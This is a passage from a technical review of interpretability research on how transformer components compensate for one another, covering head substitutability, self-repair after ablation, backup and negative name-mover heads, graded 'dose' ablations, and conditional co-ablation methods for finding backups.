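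Pairwise scores are also not enough to plan the removal of many heads, because two removed heads may depend on the same substitute. The experimenters tried every possible set of three heads in the last layer of a 12-head vision transformer, switching off the other nine without any rescaling. Keeping the set that best preserved each image's prediction gave 81.5 percent accuracy, compared with 81.9 percent for the intact model. Keeping the three heads with the highest Taylor importance gave 80.6 percent. Accuracy depended little on which heads were kept in this layer, although the predicted probabilities changed about 2.6 times as much with the Taylor set.

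### An apparent counterexample from particle physics

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the opposite pattern, in which heads with similar outputs were also redundant. Its model has four layers of four heads and about 1.3 million parameters, and it classifies jets by whether they came from a top quark. The study compared the average outputs of the six most important heads over 3,000 jets, then removed those heads one at a time and in pairs. Damage is the drop in the model's preference for the correct answer on top-quark jets. The table lists every pair within a layer, where L0H1 is head 1 of layer 0. The single-head figures are calculated from the published sums.

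| Pair | Cosine | Damage, first head removed | Damage, second head removed | Sum | Damage, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.64 |

The study counts a pair of heads as redundant if removing both does less damage than the sum of the two separate removals. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same rule to attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. But when two heads can replace each other, most of the damage appears only once both are gone, so the joint damage should exceed the sum. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) defines redundancy as joint damage above the sum. Joint damage below the sum fits better with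 heads that later layers need together, since losing one already does much of the harm.

The numbers have a more serious problem. The measured damage from removing L0H1 alone is 1.51, but removing L0H2 as well supposedly halves it. In all four pairs, the joint damage equals the damage from removing the less important head alone, to within rounding. Most likely, the code removed only one head whenever both were in the same layer. If so, the joint figures give no evidence about redundancy within a layer.

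Another experiment in the same study gives more usable evidence. It started with only L0H1 switched on, then added the other five heads one by one, measuring AUC each time. Adding L0H2 raised AUC only from 0.905 to 0.909, as one would expect if L0H1 already did most of L0H2's work. But adding L1H3 raised it from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain from any added head. L1H0 was already on at that point, so it had clearly not been doing L1H3's job, even though the two heads' average outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

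Heads with different attention patterns also produced similar outputs. L0H1 attends mainly to pairs of particles with a low combined mass (correlation −0.43), and L0H2 mainly to pairs with a high combined mass (correlation +0.50).

A corrected experiment could confirm the redundancy without contradicting the CFS results. CFS compares heads on one input at a time, whereas averaging over 3,000 jets removes most of what is specific to each jet. Two heads can therefore have similar averages but respond very differently to individual jets.

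The selection of heads also makes the jet comparison hard to interpret. Every pair within a layer had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and every pair from different layers was below 0.5. Any difference between the two groups could therefore be due to whether the heads share a layer, rather than how similar they are. Similarity varies more within a layer in larger models. According to *HydraHead* (2026), in many layers of Qwen3-1.7B the least similar pair of heads has a cosine similarity near zero.

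Model size and the number of heads are less convincing explanations. Substitutability increased with size in the CFS experiments, so a tiny model should have less of it. The experiments also included training three language models with the same number of parameters but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. The average score of the best substitute rose with the number of heads, from 0.201 to 0.213 to 0.258. When only two candidates were allowed, the scores were 0.141, 0.124 and 0.137, so more heads seem to help mainly by providing more candidates. The jet classifier has very few candidates because it has only four heads per layer.

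The number of classes may matter more. The jet classifier chooses between two classes, so a single number describes its prediction. Almost any head that affects this number could restore it after rescaling, however different its output. Most pairs of heads would then have high CFS scores, with little variation for similarity to predict. The vision experiments compared probabilities over as many as 1,000 classes, which are much harder to restore by adjusting one scaling factor.

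### Swapping whole layers

In related work on language models, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested whole layers in two ways. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, and interchange swaps the positions of two layers. Both tests measure how much the model's predictions change.

Garcia also used such tests to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, and testing the predictions directly again worked better than comparing representations. Deleting the layer chosen by CKA, which compares representations, raised perplexity by 9.6 percent. Deleting the one chosen by the interchange test raised it by 2.5 percent. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3 and 10.2 percent.

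The direct tests did not always agree either, so a claim that two components are interchangeable is incomplete without naming the test used. In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by interchange was several times less harmful than choosing them by replacement, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two worked equally well. The effect of copying weights between layers also depended on the direction. For the median pair of neighboring layers in Qwen3-8B, copying in the worse direction changed the predictions about 1.5 times as much as copying in the other.

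### Similar meanings and shared directions

Researchers sometimes compare components by what they respond to instead of by their outputs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this for neurons in image classifiers. They collected the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly, converted them into vectors with a separate vision model, and averaged the vectors for each neuron. Two neurons count as semantically similar if their averages have a high cosine similarity.

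They warn that semantic redundancy might not imply functional redundancy. For example, zebra stripes and boarfish stripes have similar meanings, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them for opposite purposes. One of their models had more than a hundred neurons related to dogs. Some of these may be needed to distinguish breeds, so we can't tell from their number how many the model could lose.

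It is also possible to compare heads without running the model. Each of a head's weight matrices picks out a set of directions in the residual stream that the head can read from or write to. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two such sets overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

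Here $m$ is the number of dimensions in each set, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-aligned directions of the two sets, taken in order. In GPT-2 Small, where heads have 64 dimensions and the stream has 768, the score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical sets. Two random sets would score about $64^2/768 = 5.3$. Mixing the coordinates inside a head doesn't change its set of directions, so this measure avoids the problem with comparing parameters entry by entry.

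Heads with the same known function tended to overlap more. The measure ranked a pair with the same known function above a pair without one about 81 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for CKA applied to the weights. But same-function pairs are rare, and the average precision was only 0.047, so most highly ranked pairs did not share a known function. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the scores against existing labels and did not replace any heads. Two heads could write to the same directions while attending to different tokens or pushing the prediction opposite ways.

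None of these experiments tested single attention neurons, for which cosine similarity has a further limitation. Each neuron is one coordinate of a head's output and scales a fixed row of $W_O$. The cosine similarity between two neurons' contributions after the projection therefore has the same magnitude at every token where both are active, though its sign can change. If the best substitutes for a neuron vary from input to input, as they did for heads in the vision experiments, this magnitude cannot reflect that variation.

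## How later layers respond when a component is removed

Since 2022, researchers have removed a component and recorded how much each later component then contributes to the prediction. This directly measures how later components respond to the removal, which comparing components in the intact model cannot show. The researchers removed heads, whole layers or MLP neurons, not single attention neurons.

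### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and predicts the tokens with the highest logits. To get the logits, it rescales the final residual stream (layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, if we hold the rescaling factor fixed. Rushing and Nanda call a component's term in the correct next token's logit its direct effect. For a component with output $c$,

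$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{w\cdot c}{S},$$

where $w$ is the correct token's unembedding vector and $S$ is the rescaling factor. A value neuron has a direct effect too, with $c$ equal to its scaled row of $W_O$. Query and key neurons add nothing to the stream themselves, so removing one changes the direct effect of its whole head.

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the correct logit when all later layers run on the altered stream. If nothing later reacted, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect did. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

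$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The direct effect changed by −0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. If removing the head had lowered the logit by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, meaning the removal also disrupted later components.

The measure works best for late components. An early component may have almost no direct effect and matter only because later heads read its output. The gap then roughly equals the total effect and cannot show whether anything replaced the lost information.

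### Backup heads in a name-completion task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear case of backup in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, a sentence might mention a shopping trip by Mary and John and then continue "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

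Three "name mover" heads near the end of the model write most of the answer. At the last token, they attend to earlier names, mostly the right one, and copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a single name. In more than 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

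Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but deleted which name was repeated. After they removed the name movers, other heads that normally did not copy the answer began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers, and pointed out that the structure researchers find in a model can therefore depend on what they have already removed.

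The backup heads are dormant on this task, but Rushing and Nanda report that some of them also move names in the intact model when the text is more varied.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had caused the backup behavior. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

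The experiment used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing the layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. It then compared each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token before and after the removal.

For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 and hardly changed the other attention layers. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

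Later MLPs also changed. Many lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the removal. At middle layers, the attention and MLP changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The removed layer's direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation between prompts.

After removals in early layers, attention contributed much of the response. By layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than before the removal, so other attention layers were hardly taking over.

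McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. A component passes on a signal $x = u$, and a later one adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component cancels the signal, and the output is 0 with or without the first component. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, the output is always $u$. Removing the first component has no total effect in either case, but the signal reaches the output only in the second.

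### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether removing a single head on ordinary text also triggers self-repair. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output in turn with that head's output on unrelated text. They repeated the test in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because most heads matter on few tokens, for each head they averaged self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

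In all the model families, later layers partly compensated for the removal of many late-layer heads, but the correct logit still usually fell a little. Compensation varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted how much the correct logit fell.

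Some heads may not be repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda report informally that they saw no sign of repair for heads that attend to the previous token or help the model continue a repeated sequence. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation, and identified two mechanisms that each partly explain it.

### Rescaling by layer normalization

Even heads in the last layer of the Pythia models were repaired. These models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after those heads. Only the final layer normalization can respond. It divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, which amplifies everything that remains:

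$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half the loss because it applies to the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had its largest direct effect. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zeroing. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset an average of about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough figure. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and replacing negative values with 0 raises the average.

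Rescaling can restore some of the model's confidence, but not the missing information. If removing the name movers left "Mary" and "John" with equal logits, multiplying both by 1.02 would leave them equal.

For a single value neuron, the size of this effect depends on the direction of its contribution. If the contribution is parallel to the rest of the stream, removing it changes only the stream's length, and rescaling undoes the loss completely. If it is perpendicular and accounts for a share $g$ of the stream's squared length, $S/S'$ is $1/\sqrt{1-g}$. A ratio of 1.02 would then require $g$ to be about 4 percent, far more than a typical neuron's share.

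### Later neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda call their other mechanism anti-erasure. A later MLP neuron partly cancels an earlier component's contribution, so when that component is removed, the neuron has less to cancel. McGrath and colleagues had already seen this behavior in MLPs, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons.

The self-repair formula gives the same result for anti-erasure and a true backup. In the table, the removed component adds 1 to the correct logit, and one other component responds.

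| Other component | Its contribution, before and after | Correct logit, before and after | Loss | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the signal | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3, then 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backs up the signal | 0, then 0.7 | 1, then 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When a backup compensates for a removed component, 70 percent of the original logit survives because another component supplies it. Erasure is also a form of compensation, but nothing substitutes for the removed component and none of the original logit survives. The loss is small only because the erasing neuron had already cancelled most of the signal in the intact model.

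In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer and looked at the tokens where that layer did the most to repair the loss. The neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of the selected tokens.

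These shares may exaggerate the importance of single neurons, because picking the largest change among thousands favors large values. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer changed a little, and that these changes mostly cancelled each other out. The most helpful neurons differed between prompts, much as the best substitute heads differed between images. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

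### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase signals. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small (L10H7), one of the two negative name movers. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". The researchers call this behavior copy suppression and estimate that it accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

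In the IOI task, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit through copy suppression. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution changed after removing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total self-repair.

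The backup heads worked differently:

| Type of head | How the name movers affect its attention to "Mary" | What it does to the logit of "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Increase it | Lowers it | Attends less, so lowers the logit less |
| Backup | Reduce it | Raises it | Attends more, so raises the logit more |

McDougall and colleagues also tested which part of the name movers' output the later heads respond to. They deleted the direction that directly raises the logit of the right name. Deleting it made little difference to most backup heads, so other information in the name movers' output must be suppressing them.

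Rushing and Nanda suggest that this information might signal that a task is already done. Under their "iterative inference" hypothesis, several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it writes a signal that suppresses the later ones. To test this, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began moving names. They call the hypothesis speculative, and it does not explain why some kinds of heads do not seem to be repaired.

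### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares a model only with and without a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, describes experiments that changed a component's signal gradually instead. According to the paper, later components always respond to that component in the same way, with no special reaction to damage, and ablation makes the response visible.

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The experiments measured the margin, which is how much higher the model scored the right verdict than the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin.

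Let a core neuron have the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. With midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a'-a$, a dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At a dose of +1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, its value is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it has its value for the other statement, so its signal is reversed.

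Any replacement value corresponds to some dose. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which overshoots a full reversal. If the values are 3 and 2.5, setting it to zero is a dose of −11. The same ablation can therefore give two prompts very different doses. This might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed, although the dose experiments did not test the heads they studied.

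At each dose, the experimenters measured how much a later component $r$ supported the right verdict. They replaced its value with the one it took on the partner statement at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result $E_r$ means that the component supported the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposed it. Between doses of +1 and −1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

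$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and the gain $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to that signal. The constant can differ between true and false statements, but the gain is the same for both. A component with a positive gain is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on. One with a negative gain is called a counterweight because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

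In one Mistral neuron, the constant averages −0.393 and the gain is −0.398. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed and about 0 when it is reversed. Removing the signal halves the neuron's opposition but does not make it support the verdict. The same is true of the strongest counterweights in the other three models. They start to support the verdict at extreme doses, but in Qwen only beyond a full reversal, at doses the neuron would not normally receive.

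Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, all with gains reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The experimenters had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for components in general.

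Most of these components were MLP neurons, but ten of the 68 were single coordinates of a head's output, which correspond to value neurons. All ten were counterweights, with gains of only −0.001 to −0.006, compared with −0.03 to −1.16 for the strongest MLP neuron in each model. This is direct evidence that individual attention neurons can respond when an earlier component changes. It does not show what happens after an attention neuron is removed, because the core always consisted of MLP neurons.

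The experimenters also tested the lines, which they had fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, against contributions measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model.

The weights partly predicted the gains. A later component tended to have a larger gain, whether positive or negative, if its input weights aligned with the direction that the core writes to. The rank correlation was 0.73 overall and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. However, the alignment does not predict whether a component is a relay or a counterweight, and it correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the intact model as with the gain.

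The experimenters also returned to the IOI task, varying the signal from two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 responded most strongly, with a gain of −0.886, and the next strongest gain was −0.127. Five of the seven were backup heads. Two other backup heads hardly responded, possibly because the third name mover was still intact.

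The remaining head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7, which was also changing. When the experimenters also controlled L10H7, the response became nearly linear.

The paper's main experiments covered only one task and one answer position, and the law fails beyond a full reversal, where responses level off. The test at half doses shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. Estimating the response at a missing dose by interpolating between the measurements on either side gave about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, and a quadratic curve did even better.

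Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the neurons checked for it. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

### Switching on or ceasing to oppose

Wang and colleagues described heads that take on a role only after the usual heads are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead attributes the backup to an influence that was already active. This disagreement mixes two questions. One is whether the response starts suddenly or grows in proportion to the lost signal, and the other is whether the responding component was silent or opposing the answer before the removal.

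The table shows three made-up components whose contributions all rise by 0.8 between the intact model and a full reversal. An experiment that measured only those two points would show the same change in each.

| Dose | Backup that switches on | Proportional backup | Standing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| +½ | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −½ | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
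| −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both components on the right follow the dose law exactly, with a gain of −0.4. A backup can therefore be completely inactive in the intact model and still follow the law, as long as it responds gradually. The law rules out the sudden start in the switching column.

A negative gain does not mean that a component pushes against the right answer either. One attention direction in Mistral has a constant of +0.302 and a gain of −0.083. It contributes about 0.22 toward the verdict in the intact model and about 0.39 at a full reversal, so it is not a dormant backup and does not push against the verdict. In the IOI task, one of the seven counterweights is the third name mover, which helps produce the right name in the intact model.

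The evidence favors a gradual response over a switch. The half-dose results lay fairly close to the lines, whereas a switch would have left a component at its resting value until the signal fell far enough. Rushing and Nanda found similar evidence in an earlier experiment. When they fed a head's own output back into its input, the direct effect of some heads fell in proportion to the amount added.

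The dose results are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they could show a gradual slope even if a component switched on suddenly at a different dose for each prompt. Plotting the response separately for each prompt would help rule this out.

At low doses, disturbing two core neurons together also produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to disturbing each one alone. If the two responses were independent and proportional, the combined response would equal that sum. The paper's explanation is that when only one core neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

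When a component is removed, some later components begin to supply the lost signal, while others merely stop cancelling it. In the intact model, L10H7 opposes the correct name on the IOI task, and it does so less when the name movers are removed. The backup heads, by contrast, begin to supply the name. McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers suppress the backup heads' attention fits both the original description and the dose account, since a constant influence can suppress a backup head. A claim that other neurons took over needs to distinguish between these two responses.

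### What later attention outputs would show

Suppose each of the three made-up components is an attention layer whose output has two coordinates. The first is the layer's contribution from the table above, and the second is an unrelated signal that stays at 1. The next table gives the cosine similarity between each layer's output and its intact output.

| Dose | Backup that switches on | Proportional backup | Standing opponent |
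|---|---|---|---|
| +½ | 1 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.928 | 0.957 |
| −½ | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| −1 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |

At a full reversal, similarity is the same for the switch, the proportional backup and the standing opponent. A graded experiment would reveal the switch, because similarity stays at 1 until the switch begins. It would not clearly separate the other two, because similarity falls smoothly for both.

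In this example, each backup's output at a full reversal is 1.28 times as long as before, while the opponent's is 0.78 times as long. In a real layer, unrelated changes could hide this difference in length, so measuring the output along the direction that affects the answer is safer. Along that direction, a backup's output moves from around zero to a positive value, and an opponent's moves from a negative value toward zero.

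Self-repair can happen without changing later attention outputs. The final layer normalization comes after every attention layer, so it can amplify the correct logit while those outputs stay the same. Late MLPs can also restore part of the logit with little or no change in later attention, as they did when McGrath and colleagues removed layer 23. High similarity in later attention layers is therefore evidence against attention heads taking over, but not against self-repair elsewhere.

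Similarity in the residual stream can be more informative about recovery, at least in small models. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted the input text instead of removing components. In attention-only models, higher cosine similarity to the uncorrupted stream at the last token predicted that the model would still answer correctly, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. In larger pretrained models, detectors trained on the full stream captured information about recovery that cosine similarity missed.

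## Finding substitutes with a second ablation

If one component compensates for another, the model should depend on it more once the other is gone. Co-ablation tests this by removing a second component after the first and checking whether that does more damage than removing it from the intact model. The experiments in this section removed attention heads or MLP neurons, so the method needs some adapting for attention neurons.

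### How the damage from two removals combines

Let $D(A)$ be the damage from removing component A, measured as the fall in the margin between the right answer and the wrong one. The interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

The difference $D(A,B) - D(A)$ is the damage from removing B when A is already removed. The interaction is therefore positive when B matters more without A, and negative when it matters less. The table shows five made-up cases.

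| Relation between A and B | Damage, A removed | Damage, B removed | Damage, both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Later layers need both together | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two copies, either one enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B backs up A | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B erases most of A's signal | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the last case, B is an eraser. A adds 2 to the margin and B cancels 1.4 of it, so removing B alone raises the margin by 1.4. The interaction is the same as for a backup, although nothing replaces A. Removing B after A distinguishes the two, because this lowers the margin by 1.4 if B is a backup and has no effect if B is an eraser.

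Two copies of a neuron also interact positively, even if neither changes when the other is switched off. A positive interaction is therefore evidence either that the neurons are redundant or that one reacts to the loss of the other, but it doesn't show which.

Margins and logits are also safer measures of interaction than probabilities or KL divergence. Suppose two heads each add 3 to a logit margin of 6 between two possible answers, and neither affects the other. Their interaction measured on the margin is 0. But the probability of the right answer falls from 0.998 to 0.953 when one head is switched off and to 0.5 when both are, which gives an interaction of 0.41. KL divergence from the intact prediction has a similar problem, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change.

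### Searching for backups of a removed set

Conditional Co-Ablation, which Gong and colleagues published in July 2026, searches for the backups of a whole set of components $S$. It removes each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost $S$:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\emptyset} - z_u).$$

Here $z$ is the model's list of logits, and the subscript shows which components are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a change in the logits, computed as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount counts as zero, since it doesn't affect the prediction.

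A component scores zero if removing it has the same effect with or without $S$, however important the component is. A component that perfectly erases the output of $S$ scores below zero, because removing it changes the intact model but not the model without $S$. Two copies of the same component can score above zero even if their outputs never change.

The same paper explains with a small example why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary components work and 0 once they are gone, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, normally 1. The logits are

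$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the signal that the model needs. A third component, $n$, is also active, but the logits don't depend on it. While $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to each is zero. Once $q=0$, the bracket equals $b$, so removing the backup deletes the signal while removing $n$ still has no effect. No score based on a component's own activation, gradient or single-removal effect in the intact model can separate the two.

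Other measurements from the intact model can still help find backups. In GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last token to the correct name identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.96, but this requires knowing in advance what the backups do. Ranking heads by how closely the length of their output tracks that of the primary heads gave an AUC of 0.93.

### Results on the name-completion task

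Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. They zeroed the three name-mover heads and scored the other 141 heads, including eight that the original study had identified as backups. Zeroing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, although these heads had directly contributed 2.52. The table shows how the direct contributions changed.

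| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The contribution of the other heads rose by 1.17, slightly more than the 1.11 gained by the backups, although the paper credits the backups with keeping the margin high. Part of the other heads' increase probably comes from the negative name movers lowering the margin less.

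Removing all eight reduced performance more once the name movers were gone, as one would expect from backups. The reduction was 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 without the name movers, so the interaction between the two groups was 0.72.

The score ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best importance score from the intact model, but only four of its eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. Scoring heads only by their effect after the first removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gave an AUC of 0.758. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984, but division becomes unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model.

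Several checks support the result:

- **Other removed heads.** From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the experimenters kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and size of the change in the logits. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The score therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the model has suffered.
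- **Normalization.** Holding the normalization factors at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the signal.
- **Labels.** The list of known backups came from an experiment that removed the same name movers, which makes the test partly circular. On a second list of five dormant heads, compiled without removing the name movers, the AUC was 0.983.

The experimenters also weakened the name movers in steps of 25 percent. The average damage from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases fit the gradual response that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes better than they fit a sudden switch, although these figures are also averages over prompts.

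The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, the experimenters removed the four main induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, plus ten heads chosen by the score. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. The ratio averaged 6.70 across model families. The gradient score that reached only 0.665 on the name task did just as well here, with an average ratio of 6.86, although it uses only the intact model.

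### Freezing the candidates

The freezing test asks whether a candidate's reaction makes up for part of the loss. It removes $S$, holds the candidates at the outputs they had in the intact model, and lets everything else run normally. With $m$ for the margin, the cost of freezing a set of candidates $X$ is

$$m(S\ \text{removed}) - m(S\ \text{removed},\ X\ \text{frozen}).$$

This comes closest to testing takeover directly, because it blocks only the candidates' reaction and leaves in place whatever they were already doing. Applied to three of the made-up pairs above, it gives these results:

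| Relation between A and B | Cost of removing B after A | Cost of freezing B after A |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either one enough | 2 | 0 |
| B backs up A | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B erases most of A's signal | 0 | 1.4 |

Freezing has no effect on the copies, since B's output never changed. A frozen backup stays inactive, while a frozen eraser keeps subtracting 1.4 even though A's signal is gone. Freezing therefore distinguishes a reaction from static redundancy, but only the second removal shows whether the reacting component supplies the lost signal or just stops subtracting from it.

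On the name task, freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Losing the name movers therefore lowered the margin by 0.28 when the backups could react and by 0.85 when they could not. Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered the margin by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37.

A large drop in performance when heads are frozen does not by itself show that they are backups. Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest on the gradient score reduced performance by 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. Gong and colleagues also chose heads by how much each head's direct contribution rose after the removal. Freezing these heads reduced performance by 1.62. The set repeatedly included L10H7, a negative name mover.

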